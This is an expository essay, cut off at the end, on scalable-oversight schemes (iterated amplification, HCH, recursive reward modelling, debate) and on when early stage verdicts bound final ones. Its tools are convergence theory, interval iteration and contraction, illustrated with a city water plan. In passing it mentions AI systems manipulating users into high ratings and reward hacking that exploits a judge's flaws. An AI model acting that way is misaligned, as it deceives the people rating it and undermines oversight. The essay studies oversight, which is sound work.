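# When early verdicts bound final ones in iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate

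## Judging values by a repeated process: amplification, reward modelling and debate

An iterative value specification scheme defines the right judgment on a question as the outcome of a process that runs in stages. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, set out three such schemes in 2018: iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate. In all three, a person judges with help from AI systems, and the help is supposed to improve as the process goes on. The *stage verdict* is the answer the process gives if it stops after a stated number of stages. The *final verdict* is the answer it would settle on if it continued without limit, where such an answer exists. Anyone who uses a scheme acts on a stage verdict, so it matters how much they can learn from it about the final one.

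The schemes respond to a shortage of supervision. A learning system needs a signal that distinguishes good behaviour from bad. The rules of Go provide that signal, and a person can provide it for labelling photographs. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can do the job or understand enough of it to judge an AI's performance. Waiting for the results is slow, and using a convenient substitute signal is risky because a system that maximises users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings.

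Take a city council that must decide whether to approve a water plan. The plan runs to 900 pages and proposes a reservoir, new mains and thirty years of higher tariffs. The council wants a score from 0 (reject) to 1 (approve). An engineer who skims the plan in an afternoon can produce a score, and so can a model that copies engineers, but neither score deserves much trust. (All figures for the water plan are invented for illustration.)

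### Amplification and distillation

Amplification means improving a judge by letting it consult copies or assistants on parts of the question. Distillation means training a faster model to imitate the amplified judge. Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model X, and a round of their method goes like this:

1. H receives a question and picks a subquestion whose answer would help.
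2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H repeats this a fixed number of times and then composes an answer to the original question.
3. X trains on many such pairs of question and answer, until it can predict what H and the copies of X would have said together.
4. The improved X takes over as the assistant, and the process starts again.

Human time is limited, so a second model learns to imitate H's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and combining the replies. This model then generates most of the training data. In the 2018 implementation, all these steps run in parallel and the rounds overlap, but the process is easier to follow when described as separate rounds.

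For the water plan, H is the council's reviewer. At the start X answers at random, so the reviewer ignores it and scores the plan 0.70 on a first reading. Suppose the reviewer then splits the question into supply in a drought (weight 0.5), cost (0.3) and fairness of the tariffs (0.2). After one distillation, X answers each part about as well as the unaided reviewer would. It gives scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the weighted total is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.65. After a second distillation, X answers each part about as well as a reviewer with assistants would. It now takes account of rainfall records and leaking pipes, and the drought score drops to 0.5. The cost score rises to 0.6, and the total is 0.25 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.53. One more round gives scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, for a total of 0.56.

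The stage verdicts are therefore 0.70, 0.65, 0.53 and 0.56, with successive changes of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.03. Nothing in the procedure forces those changes to shrink, so the next round could still reveal a fault in the dam even though the last change was small.

Christiano and colleagues stress that there is no outside measure of a good answer. The objective is implicit in how the human weighs and combines the subanswers, which usually requires value judgments as well as facts. The copies of X need not collaborate efficiently for the paper's key assumption to hold. X can still learn if ten copies working with H do even slightly better than one copy alone. The 2018 experiments left open whether people can usefully split up real questions, because a hand-written program did the splitting.

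### HCH, the endless tree of consultations

If distillation worked perfectly, each round would let X stand in for a deeper tree of people consulting people. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised, infinitely deep version of this tree. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Paul Christiano offered this as the best precise definition he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

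Even a finite piece of the tree is enormous. A commenter asked Christiano what ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and ten queries. That tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 working days, or about three million years of labour. Christiano guessed that, with a somewhat stronger set-up, it could achieve something like getting from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. Distillation is needed because trees like this are too expensive to run.

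HCH also poses a logical difficulty because it is a *fixed point*, meaning that its answer to a question has to equal the answer Hugh gives after consulting HCH. Suppose the reviewer passes the water question to the machine unchanged and repeats whatever comes back. If v is the score, the only condition on it is v = v, which every number from 0 to 1 satisfies. Christiano accepted the point. When the chain of questions never ends, specifying the human does not determine the answer, and someone has to rule out the bad solutions.

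The solution in principle is to allow only subquestions that are strictly smaller than the question they serve. In one of the 2018 test tasks, the model has to say where an item ends up after 63 applications of the same shuffle. H answers by halving, which reduces 63 applications to 31, then 15, 7, 3 and 1, and the result of a single application can be looked up. Five levels of consultation therefore settle the question for good. A question like "are these tariffs fair?" has no obvious base case of this kind. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that careful decomposition should in theory leave amplification with one fixed point, but that real training stops at finite depth and people will not always manage strict reductions. Several fixed points are then possible, and the early models' guesses may determine which of them training reaches. The definition of a final verdict therefore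 needs the qualification "where such an answer exists".

### Recursive reward modelling

In amplification as described so far, X learns by imitation, whereas in reward modelling an agent learns by trial and error. A user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent learns to earn a high predicted reward. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose recursive reward modelling, which extends this method to outcomes that the user cannot evaluate alone. The first agent, A₁, learns from the user's unaided feedback, and each later agent, Aₖ, learns from feedback that the user gives with help from Aₖ₋₁. Leike and colleagues regard this as a form of iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation.

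For the water plan, A₁ might learn to summarise hydrology reports, and the reviewer can check its summaries against a few pages of text. A₂ learns to test whether the drought figures follow from the data, and the reviewer uses A₁'s summaries to grade its work. A₃ learns to score the whole plan and give reasons, and the reviewer grades A₃ with help from A₂.

The reasons are essential because the approach assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, and Leike and colleagues concede that this can fail for yes-or-no questions. Checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. They propose requiring an explanation, which is usually easier to assess than to write. Approving a water plan is close to a yes-or-no question, so a reviewer given only a score of 0.56 still has the same 900 pages to review.

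The assistants together also have to cover every part of the evaluation. If none of them looks at the river downstream, A₃ can ignore the river in its scores without losing reward. And the reviewer leaves a larger share of the evaluation to the assistants at each step. Leike and colleagues considered it an important open question whether the assistants' mistakes grow or die out over successive steps.

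### Debate

Debate uses two opposing AI agents, whereas the other schemes use AI assistants. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge, who may know far less than either agent, reads the exchange and picks the winner of this zero-sum game. The agents improve by self-play, as the Go program AlphaZero did. After training, users can take the agents' opening answers without running the rest of the debate.

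Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues think should be tested in each setting. Suppose Alice argues for the water plan and Bob against it. Bob says that the reservoir fills only in wet decades. Alice replies that a pipeline from a neighbouring river covers the dry ones, and Bob answers that the contract for that water lapses in year eight. The judge's score might start at 0.7 and move to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 after these three statements. The judge may feel sure at any of these points, but the debate is meant to continue until one side resigns because it sees nothing it could add that would change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues say the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge at the end, and they suggest checking for this by asking for the judge's opinion along the way.

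A debate follows one line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones, but that one line can settle the matter. Suppose the case for new water mains depends on Alice's claim that the old ones leak 20 million litres a day across 1,024 metered zones. The judge cannot visit every zone, so Alice has to state the loss for each half of the city, say 12 million and 8 million, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the two figures is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats. After ten splits a single zone remains, and the judge reads its meter. Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to settle disputes about how many prime numbers lie below some large bound.

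They also state the general result as a theorem. Replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alice wins a debate on question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

or in words, if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge rules for her. With a single statement and no opponent, this covers the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With a number of statements that grows polynomially, it covers PSPACE, the much larger class (so far as anyone knows) of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The guarantee applies to each verdict separately, but only in an idealised model where both sides play perfectly and the judge follows the program without error.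 Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy for what human judges might achieve.

PSPACE is also the class of problems that recursion of polynomial depth can solve, and amplification has this recursive structure. Irving and colleagues therefore expect amplification and debate to have similar power in theory. But in amplification an independent copy of X answers each subquestion, while in debate the reply comes from an agent with a position to defend.

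### Depth, training rounds and generations

People call all of these schemes iterative, but the word covers three kinds of repetition. *Depth* is the amount of consultation or argument on one question, with the people and models held fixed. *Training rounds* are repeated updates of a model on the process's outputs. *Generations* are successive systems, each helping to supervise the next.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies nested oversight, the simplest form of generations. A trusted model oversees a stronger model that is not yet trusted. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every handover has to succeed, so in the paper's model the probabilities multiply. If each of three handovers has a 0.9 chance of success, the whole chain has a chance of about 0.73.

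| Scheme | Depth | Training rounds | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCH | Unlimited | None | None |
| Amplification with distillation | One level per answer, on top of what X has absorbed | X learns from H and copies of X, again and again | One model, which assists in its own further training |
| Recursive reward modelling | The help available while evaluating one outcome | Reward model and agent train together at each step | Aₖ₋₁ helps to train Aₖ |
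| Debate | Number of statements | Self-play | None in the 2018 version |
| Nested oversight | Set by the form of oversight | Not part of the definition | Each overseen model becomes the next overseer |

In amplification, depth and training rounds are easy to confuse because they rise together in the ideal case. With perfect imitation, r rounds of training give X the judgment of a tree r levels deep. Real imitation is imperfect, so each further round adds new copying errors along with another level of consultation. In debate, depth and training are entirely independent. Two agents can play a million practice games, until their play stops changing, while each debate still ends after ten statements. If an eleventh statement would have changed the judge's mind, more training at the same length may never reveal this. So evidence that a process has converged in one of these senses does not show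 that it has converged in the others.

Depth is the easiest of the three to quantify. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, published by Ought, a research organisation that worked on such systems, defines f(x, n) as the answer to task x with at most n calls to a worker who has 15 minutes. HCH is the case where n has no limit. Ought hoped for a guarantee that any achievable quality of answer could be reached with a finite amount of computation. Such a guarantee would be useful, but the council could not use it to determine whether its own n was large enough.

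### Where the schemes stand, and why the final verdict stays out of sight

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that using debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback curbs reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in its judge. However, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and considers it too early to rank the oversight methods for working agents. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that amplification and debate both assume a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in one process. This fits awkwardly with current practice, in which developers build most abilities in pretraining and adjust behaviour afterwards.

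The schemes belong to a wider approach called indirect normativity, which defines what an AI should value as the outcome of idealised deliberation rather than listing the values. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, for example, defines the utility of a possible world as how good the author would judge it after idealised reflection.

Nobody can observe that outcome. HCH would need an endless supply of identical people, each paused until the copies below finish. Amplification would need endless rounds of training, and debate would need perfect players and enough statements that no further one could matter. The council has to vote long before any of that. Even thirty years of operation would show only whether the taps ran dry, not whether the reviewer, after unlimited consultation, would have thought the tariffs a fair price for keeping them running.

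## What it means for an early verdict to bound the final one

The council's reviewer has now scored the water plan four times, at 0.70, 0.65, 0.53 and 0.56. Suppose the council will approve the plan if the final verdict is above 0.5. All four scores are above 0.5, but on their own they do not rule out a fifth score of 0.2 and a final verdict of 0.1. To rule that out, the council needs to know something else about the process that limits later scores. Such limits vary considerably in strength, and it is easy to mistake a weak one for a strong one.

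### Limits, rates, stopping rules and bounds

Write vₙ for the stage verdict after n stages and v for the final verdict, where every verdict is a number from 0 to 1. The council might know any of the following:

1. *A limit exists.* For every tolerance ε > 0 there is some stage N such that all verdicts from stage N onwards lie within ε of v.
2. *The rate is known.* Someone has a procedure that takes any ε and computes a stage N(ε) with that property. Mathematicians call such a function a modulus of convergence.
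3. *The stopping rule is sound.* The rule uses only the run so far, and whenever it ends the run, the current verdict lies within ε of v.
4. *An early bound holds.* From the first n stages, someone can compute two numbers, Lₙ and Uₙ, such that v must lie between them.
5. *The decision is settled.* The whole early bound lies on one side of the threshold, so that either Lₙ > 0.5 or Uₙ ≤ 0.5.

A known rate of convergence provides both a sound stopping rule and an early bound. If the council knew that N(0.05) = 4, it could stop after the fourth score, conclude that v lies between 0.51 and 0.61, and approve the plan. One way to get such a rate is to prove that every round shrinks distances by a fixed factor. Knowing only that a limit exists is much less useful, because N could be arbitrarily large.

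Soundness and correctness are easy to achieve on their own. A rule that never stops is sound because it never stops at a wrong moment, and the interval from 0 to 1 is always a correct early bound. To be useful, a rule must also stop eventually, and a bound must exclude some possible verdicts. An early bound must always contain the final verdict, unlike a forecast range that contains it with 95% probability.

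An interval of possible final verdicts settles the vote if it lies entirely on one side of 0.5, however wide it is. The interval from 0.51 to 0.95 therefore settles the vote, while the much narrower interval from 0.499 to 0.501 leaves it open. If v is exactly 0.5, bounds that close in on it from both sides will never settle the vote. A decision can be safe even when no final verdict exists. Scores that alternate forever between 0.6 and 0.7 have no limit, but if someone can prove that they stay in that range, the council can safely decide now.

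### Processes that settle without notice

Two papers in the same 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* examined processes that guarantee little beyond having a limit. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a problem "in the limit" if, from some point on, every guess is the same correct answer. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, relaxed ordinary decision procedures by letting the procedure change its answer any finite number of times and by not requiring that anyone be able to tell when it has finished.

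The standard example is a procedure for judging whether a computer program will ever halt. The procedure runs the program step by step, printing "no" after every step at which the program is still running and "yes" from the moment it halts. If the program halts at step one million, the output is a long row of noes followed by yeses. If the program runs forever, the output is always "no", which is right from the start. In both cases the output changes at most once, so it has a limit.

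No computable rule can identify, for every program, the point at which "no" is final. Such a rule would give us a program R that correctly determines whether any given program halts. Someone could then write a program D that applies R to D's own code and does the opposite, running for ever if R's output is "halts" and halting if R's output is "runs for ever". R would be wrong about D. This proof rules out only a rule that works for all programs, and someone may still find the correct answer for a particular program by studying it closely.

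A "yes", by contrast, is final as soon as it appears. Putnam also considered procedures that change their answer at most k times, for some k that is the same for every question. Once a user has seen all k changes, the current answer is final. A user who has seen fewer cannot tell whether another is coming, so a cap on the number of changes does not bound the answer. People searching the water plan for a fault in the dam face the same lopsided situation, because finding a serious fault settles the matter and a fruitless search leaves it open. (The plan has only 900 pages, so in principle their search could end.)

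Numerical verdicts can be one-sided too. A Specker sequence is a computable sequence of rising numbers whose limit no computer can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. To build one, number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and run more and more of them side by side for longer and longer. Whenever program k halts, add 2⁻ᵏ to a running total. The total never falls and cannot exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it has a limit. Every running total is a lower bound on that limit, and the bounds improve as more programs halt.

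The number 1 is always a correct upper bound, but no computer can produce upper bounds that converge to the limit. Suppose programs 2, 3 and 5 have halted so far, which makes the total 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32 = 0.40625. A proof that the limit is below 0.5 would show that program 1 never halts, because its halting would raise the total to 0.90625. Similarly, if program k is still running, an upper bound less than 2⁻ᵏ above the current total would show that it never halts. A computer that produced upper bounds converging to the limit could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

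A lower bound alone can still settle a vote. If the council's threshold were 0.4, a total of 0.40625 would be enough to approve, and no later stage could reverse that. But if the limit were below 0.4, the running total would never be enough to show that.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, draw a similar distinction for probabilities. They construct probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic that a computer can approach only in the limit. No one knows at any finite step how close the current value is, or even whether it is too high or too low. For finite beings, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". Values that approach the limit from below at least support statements such as "the probability is at least 0.4". To the objection that statisticians rely on limits all the time, they reply that statistical theory also gives the rate at which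 estimates converge as samples accumulate, and that sensible scientists trust the results only when that rate is reasonable.

### Logical induction

Logical induction is a detailed model of a reasoner whose opinions all settle, but at a rate no computer could calculate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as a way for an agent with limited computing power to adjust its confidence in a statement while the search for a proof continues. A stage verdict is the agent's confidence on a given day, and the final verdict is the value that confidence approaches as the agent keeps thinking forever.

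*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each sentence, and a slow mechanical process adds to a list of proved theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition.

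"Logical Induction" proves that every price converges. Suppose the price of some sentence kept dropping below $0.40 and climbing back above $0.60. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, earning at least $0.20 per swing without risking more than the price of one share. If the swings never stopped, the trader's profit would grow without limit, which the definition rules out, so the price must settle.

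To prove that no computable rate exists, suppose a procedure f takes a sentence φ and a tolerance ε and computes a day after which, if φ is provable, its price always stays above 1 − ε. We could then run two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and the other for a tolerance ε and a day after f(φ, ε) on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less.

If φ is provable, the search for a proof succeeds and the search through the prices cannot. If φ is not provable, its price settles strictly below 1, so the search through the prices succeeds. (If the price settled at 1, shares in φ's negation would become ever cheaper, and a trader could buy an unlimited number of them for $1 in total, with no proof ever making them worthless.) Exactly one search always ends, and we can tell from which one whether φ is provable. No program can do that for every sentence of a theory strong enough to describe computations,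 so f cannot exist.

The definition also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that someone could set every price to 0 on day 23 and the result would still be a logical inductor with the same limits. So an observer who knows only that a reasoner is a logical inductor learns nothing about the limit from the price on day 23. The list of theorems is more informative, since a proof of φ fixes the limit of its price at 1 and a disproof fixes it at 0.

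One guarantee about timing covers sequences of theorems generated by an efficient program. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even when the proofs take far longer than n days to find. This is a strong long-run result, but it gives no day by which prices must be close to 1, so it does not guarantee that any particular theorem will have a price near 1 on its day.

### Small changes and interval iteration

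Without a known rate, people often stop when the verdict has stopped moving much. A very simple process shows how badly this can fail. At each step there is a 0.001 chance of reaching a goal, and after a failure the process tries again. The quantity to compute is the chance of ever reaching the goal, which is 1. Allowing n steps gives

vₙ = 1 − 0.999ⁿ,

so v₁ = 0.001 and v₂ = 0.001999. The change between them is 0.000999. A rule that stops as soon as the change falls below 0.001 therefore stops at about 0.002, when the right answer is 1. The distance still to go is the sum of all the changes still to come, and one small change puts no limit on that sum. Here it takes 6,905 steps to get within 0.001 of the answer.

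Engineers who check the reliability of computer systems had the same problem for years. They often model a system as a Markov decision process, which combines choices with chance, and want the probability that the system ever reaches some target state. The usual method, value iteration, computes the highest or lowest probability of reaching the target within n steps and increases n until the result hardly changes. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), all the available software once relied on best-effort stopping rules with no guarantees.

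Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, demonstrated the danger with what amounts to a coin-tossing game on a row of 21 squares. A counter starts in the middle and moves one square left or right. After that, each toss either moves it one square further out or sends it back to the middle. By symmetry, the chance that it finishes at the left end is 1/2. They ran the problem in PRISM, a standard program for such models, set to stop once a step changed the values by less than 0.001. PRISM stopped after 10 steps with a probability of 0.000977 and reported convergence. When they measured each change relative to the current value instead, PRISM ran for 780 steps and stopped at 0.198.

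*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) attributes the failure to value iteration approaching the answer from only one side, which gives no indication of the distance left. Haddad and Monmege's interval iteration fixes this by running the same calculation from two starting points, one with every undecided state set to 0 and the other with every undecided state set to 1. After n steps, the run from 0 gives the chance that the system has already reached the target, and the run from 1 gives the chance that it has not yet failed for good. The true probability lies between these two numbers, so it is sound to stop once they differ by no more than ε.

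In the coin-tossing game, this took 10,548 steps and gave an interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. In the process with a 0.001 chance per step, the interval after two steps runs from 0.002 to 1, which is too wide to suggest convergence.

Haddad and Monmege also prove a bound on how quickly the gap between the two runs closes. Let η be the smallest positive probability of any single move, and let I be a number of steps within which the system always has some chance of finishing, from any state and whatever choices it makes. After n blocks of I steps, the gap is at most (1 − ηᴵ)ⁿ. In the coin-tossing game η = 0.5 and I = 10, so the gap is guaranteed to reach 0.001 within 70,710 steps. Interval iteration needed about a seventh of that because it measures the gap directly. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls such a stopping rule adaptive because it can stop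 sooner when a run converges faster than the worst case. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof that the algorithm is correct.

The two runs meet only if their equation has a single solution. Suppose a system can either wait, which changes nothing, or take a gamble that reaches the target half the time. Its best chance of success satisfies v = max(v, 0.5). Starting from 0, the calculation reaches 0.5 and stays there. Starting from 1, it stays at 1, because max(1, 0.5) = 1. The interval from 0.5 to 1 contains the true value but never narrows. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) reports that loops of this kind often leave the upper bound at a trivial 1.

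Haddad and Monmege therefore change the model before starting the runs. To compute the highest chance of success, they merge each group of states in which the system could circle forever and delete the moves that only stay inside the group. With waiting deleted, both runs give 0.5. The reviewer who passes the water question unchanged to HCH creates the same kind of loop, v = v, and the bounds stay at 0 and 1 as long as the rules allow that loop. Such loops are harder to delete when people can reword a question before passing it on.

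### Filling the open questions with 0 and with 1

Interval iteration works because the calculation is monotone, meaning that the output never falls when an input rises. The same property yields early bounds for a tree of consultations if the judge's verdict is monotone in the sub-answers, which lie between 0 and 1. At stage n, the assistants have answered some sub-questions and left others open. Lₙ is the verdict with every open sub-question set to 0, and Uₙ is the verdict with every open sub-question set to 1.

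The proof works up the tree one level at a time. The true answer to an open question is at least 0 and at most 1. A judge who receives the true answers must therefore give at least the answer they would give if they received 0s instead, and at most the answer they would give if they received 1s. The judge one level higher receives these answers, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the top, so Lₙ ≤ v ≤ Uₙ at every stage.

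The bounds also never get worse. When the assistants explore a question that was assigned 0, they replace that 0 with a number that is at least 0, so Lₙ can only rise or stay the same. By symmetric reasoning, Uₙ can only fall or stay the same.

Take the water plan with the same weights as before (drought 0.5, cost 0.3, fairness 0.2), and suppose the drought score is the higher of two further scores, for the reservoir and for the pipeline, because either source would be enough. The assistants examine one item at each stage:

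| Stage | Item examined | Open items set to 0 | Open items set to 1 | Final verdict above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 1 | Open |
| 1 | Cost: 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.50 + 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.88 | Open |
| 2 | Reservoir: 0.6 | 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48 | 0.50 + 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.88 | Open |
| 3 | Fairness: 0.4 | 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.56 | 0.50 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.76 | Yes |
| 4 | Pipeline: 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | Yes |

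After stage 3 the council can approve the plan, although nobody has looked at the pipeline and the score could still be anything from 0.56 to 0.76. The order of work matters, because if the assistants had left the reservoir until last, the bounds after three stages would have been 0.36 and 0.76, and the outcome would still have been undecided.

Setting every open answer to 0 for the lower bound and to 1 for the upper bound can fail when the score uses the negation of an answer. Suppose the reviewer scores the pipeline by averaging A, the answer to "can the pipe carry enough water?", with 1 − B, where B is the answer to "will the contract lapse?". While both questions are open, setting A and B to 0 gives (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and setting them to 1 gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The two supposed bounds are equal, which would mean the score is known exactly, but it could still be 1 (if A = 1 and B = 0) or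 0 (if A = 0 and B = 1).

The fix is to carry both a lower and an upper bound up the tree and swap them at each negation. If B lies between l and u, then 1 − B lies between 1 − u and 1 − l. For the pipeline score this gives the interval from 0 to 1, which is correct. The interval can be wider than necessary. If a score averages x and 1 − x for the same open question x, it is always 0.5, but the method bounds the two terms separately and again gives 0 to 1.

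Negation can prevent a limit from existing. In an endless chain of people who each reverse the next person's reply, the verdict v satisfies v = 1 − v. If the chain stops after n people and the last person reverses a 0, the verdict is 1 when n is odd and 0 when n is even. The value 0.5 satisfies the equation, but the stage verdicts never approach it.

Debate can be scored without negations, even though whatever helps Bob hurts Alice, if the judge's score always measures Alice's success. Alice then picks the statement with the highest value and Bob picks the one with the lowest. Taking a maximum or a minimum is monotone, so the method of 0s and 1s gives bounds on the score under perfect play. A single transcript does little to narrow them. Suppose Alice has two possible openings, Bob has two possible replies to each, and the judge has scored one complete exchange at 0.7. The bounds are still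 0 and 1, because Bob's other reply might have brought the score down to 0 and Alice's other opening might have guaranteed her a 1. If the judge also scores Bob's other reply to the same opening, at 0.6, Alice can be sure of at least 0.6, so the lower bound rises to 0.6. A lower bound above 0 requires a score for every reply to at least one opening, while an upper bound below 1 requires a score for at least one reply to every opening. A real debate has thousands of possible statements, so users have to assume that training has taught the debaters to find the strongest replies, and that assumption doesn't prove a bound.

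The method also depends on the judge being monotone. A reviewer who marks the plan down because they distrust a near-perfect cost score is not monotone. Anyone can check whether a written formula is monotone, but tests of a human judge can only reveal violations, not rule them out.

The bounds also require the answers already given to stay fixed, so they remain valid when depth is added but not after retraining. In the council's original run, both bounds would have been 0.65 after one distillation, but the next round of training moved the score to 0.53.

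Even with a monotone judge and fixed answers, the bounds may never meet. If every judge in an endless tree averages the replies from below, all 0s average to 0 and all 1s average to 1, so the bounds stay at 0 and 1 at any depth. The gap can close only if the judges settle part of the answer without consulting anyone further.

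## When each round must bring the verdict closer to a fixed point

Suppose each judge in HCH's endless tree of consultations gives some weight to their own view instead of passing on a plain average. The gap between the best and worst possible final verdicts then shrinks by a known factor at every level. This is easiest to see if we picture HCH as a book instead of a tree.

The answer book lists every question that anyone in the tree could ask, with a score from 0 to 1 beside each. In one round, a person answers every question afresh, consulting the current book, and writes the new scores in a new book. This rule, F, turns a book B into a new book F(B). If the starting book contains only guesses, then after n rounds the book contains the answers that trees n levels deep would give to every question. HCH is a fixed point of F, meaning a book that F leaves unchanged. *An overview of 11 proposals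 for building safe advanced AI* (2020) accordingly describes this fixed point as the limit of amplification by imitation. Whether the rounds converge to it, and how fast, depends on F.

### The contraction theorem

Let the distance between two books be the largest difference between their scores on any one question. F is a contraction if there is a number q below 1, the contraction factor, such that for any two books A and B,

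distance(F(A), F(B)) ≤ q × distance(A, B).

Stefan Banach proved in his 1920 thesis that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that applying it repeatedly leads to that point from any start. The space must have no gaps, which is true of lists of scores from 0 to 1. If F had two fixed points, applying it would leave the distance D between them unchanged, so D ≤ qD. Since q is less than 1, D must be 0 and the two points are the same.

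The theorem also provides an early bound. Let c be the last change, meaning the distance between the last two books, and let D be the distance from the current book to the fixed point. The previous book was at most D + c from the fixed point, and the last round multiplied that distance by at most q. So D ≤ q(D + c), which rearranges to

D ≤ q/(1 − q) × c.

The result depends heavily on q:

| Contraction factor q | Distance left, at most, after a last change of 0.01 | Rounds that guarantee a distance of 0.01 from any start |
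|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 459 |

A bound of 0.99 barely constrains a score between 0 and 1. Conrad points out in *The Contraction Mapping Theorem* that the inequality is exact for straight-line rules, so no better general bound exists. For example, a person whose own view is 1 might give that view a weight of 0.01 and the book a weight of 0.99. If the book starts at 0, the first round moves the score to 0.01, and the limit is 1.

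The last column of the table uses a bound you can compute before starting. No book is further than 1 from the fixed point, so after n rounds the distance is at most qⁿ. A bound based on the last change often lets you stop earlier. Conrad applies the cosine function repeatedly, starting from 0, with a contraction factor of about 0.84. To guarantee an accuracy of 0.001, the bound based on the first step requires 51 rounds, while the bound based on the last change requires 22.

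If the council knows q, the last change therefore gives it a sound stopping rule, but c has to be the largest change anywhere in the book. Suppose the water score depends on a chain of ten questions below it, and the last of these asks for a geologist's reading, which is 1. Everyone else's own view is 0, the starting book is all 0s, and q is 0.9. The reading enters the book in the first round and moves up one question per round. A council that watched only the water score would see no change for ten rounds and could stop before the score rises to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 in the eleventh.

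The council's actual scores were 0.70, 0.65, 0.53 and 0.56. Suppose the same rule F produced all of them and no score in the book moved by more than 0.03 in the last round. If q is 0.5, the final verdict lies between 0.53 and 0.59, and the council can approve the plan. If q is 0.9, the final verdict lies between 0.29 and 0.83. The vote is safe only if the council knows that q is below 2/3, because the final verdict is then within 0.06 of 0.56 and so above 0.50.

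### Keeping some weight on one's own view

The simplest process that contracts is one in which each person uses the formula

answer = (1 − q) × own view + q × average sub-answer.

If no sub-answer changes by more than some amount, their average doesn't either, so the answer changes by at most q times that amount. If we cut the tree at depth n and guess the answers there, each guess is wrong by at most 1. Each level on the way up multiplies the error by at most q, so the final answer is wrong by at most qⁿ. For q = 0.8, that is 0.107 at depth 10 and 0.012 at depth 20. Setting all the guesses to 0 and then to 1 gives lower and upper bounds on the final answer that are exactly qⁿ apart.

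Suppose people's own views average 0.6 at every level of the water question. After eight levels, the lower bound is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8⁸) = 0.499, just short of the threshold. After nine it is 0.519, and the council can approve. If everyone consults ten others, those nine levels require 111,111,111 people, and halving the remaining gap would take about 1,300 times as many. Rewriting the book takes far less work when the list of questions is short enough, because each round adds a level to every answer at once. Distillation is meant to save work in the same way.

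In this model, a small q makes verdicts converge quickly but also limits how much deliberation can change them. The formula implies that the final verdict can't differ from a person's own view by more than q. With q = 0.1, three levels are enough to come within 0.001 of the final verdict, but a reviewer whose own view is 0.70 will never end up below 0.63, whatever the assistants find.

### Does real deliberation contract?

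The argument that it does goes like this:

1. Every round applies the same rule F.
2. The distance between two answers reflects a difference that the council cares about.
3. People always give their own judgment some weight, so no answer moves by more than q times the largest change in the book, with a single q below 1 for all questions.
4. By the contraction theorem, there is then exactly one final verdict, and the distance to it shrinks by at least the factor q in every round.

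The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to doubt.

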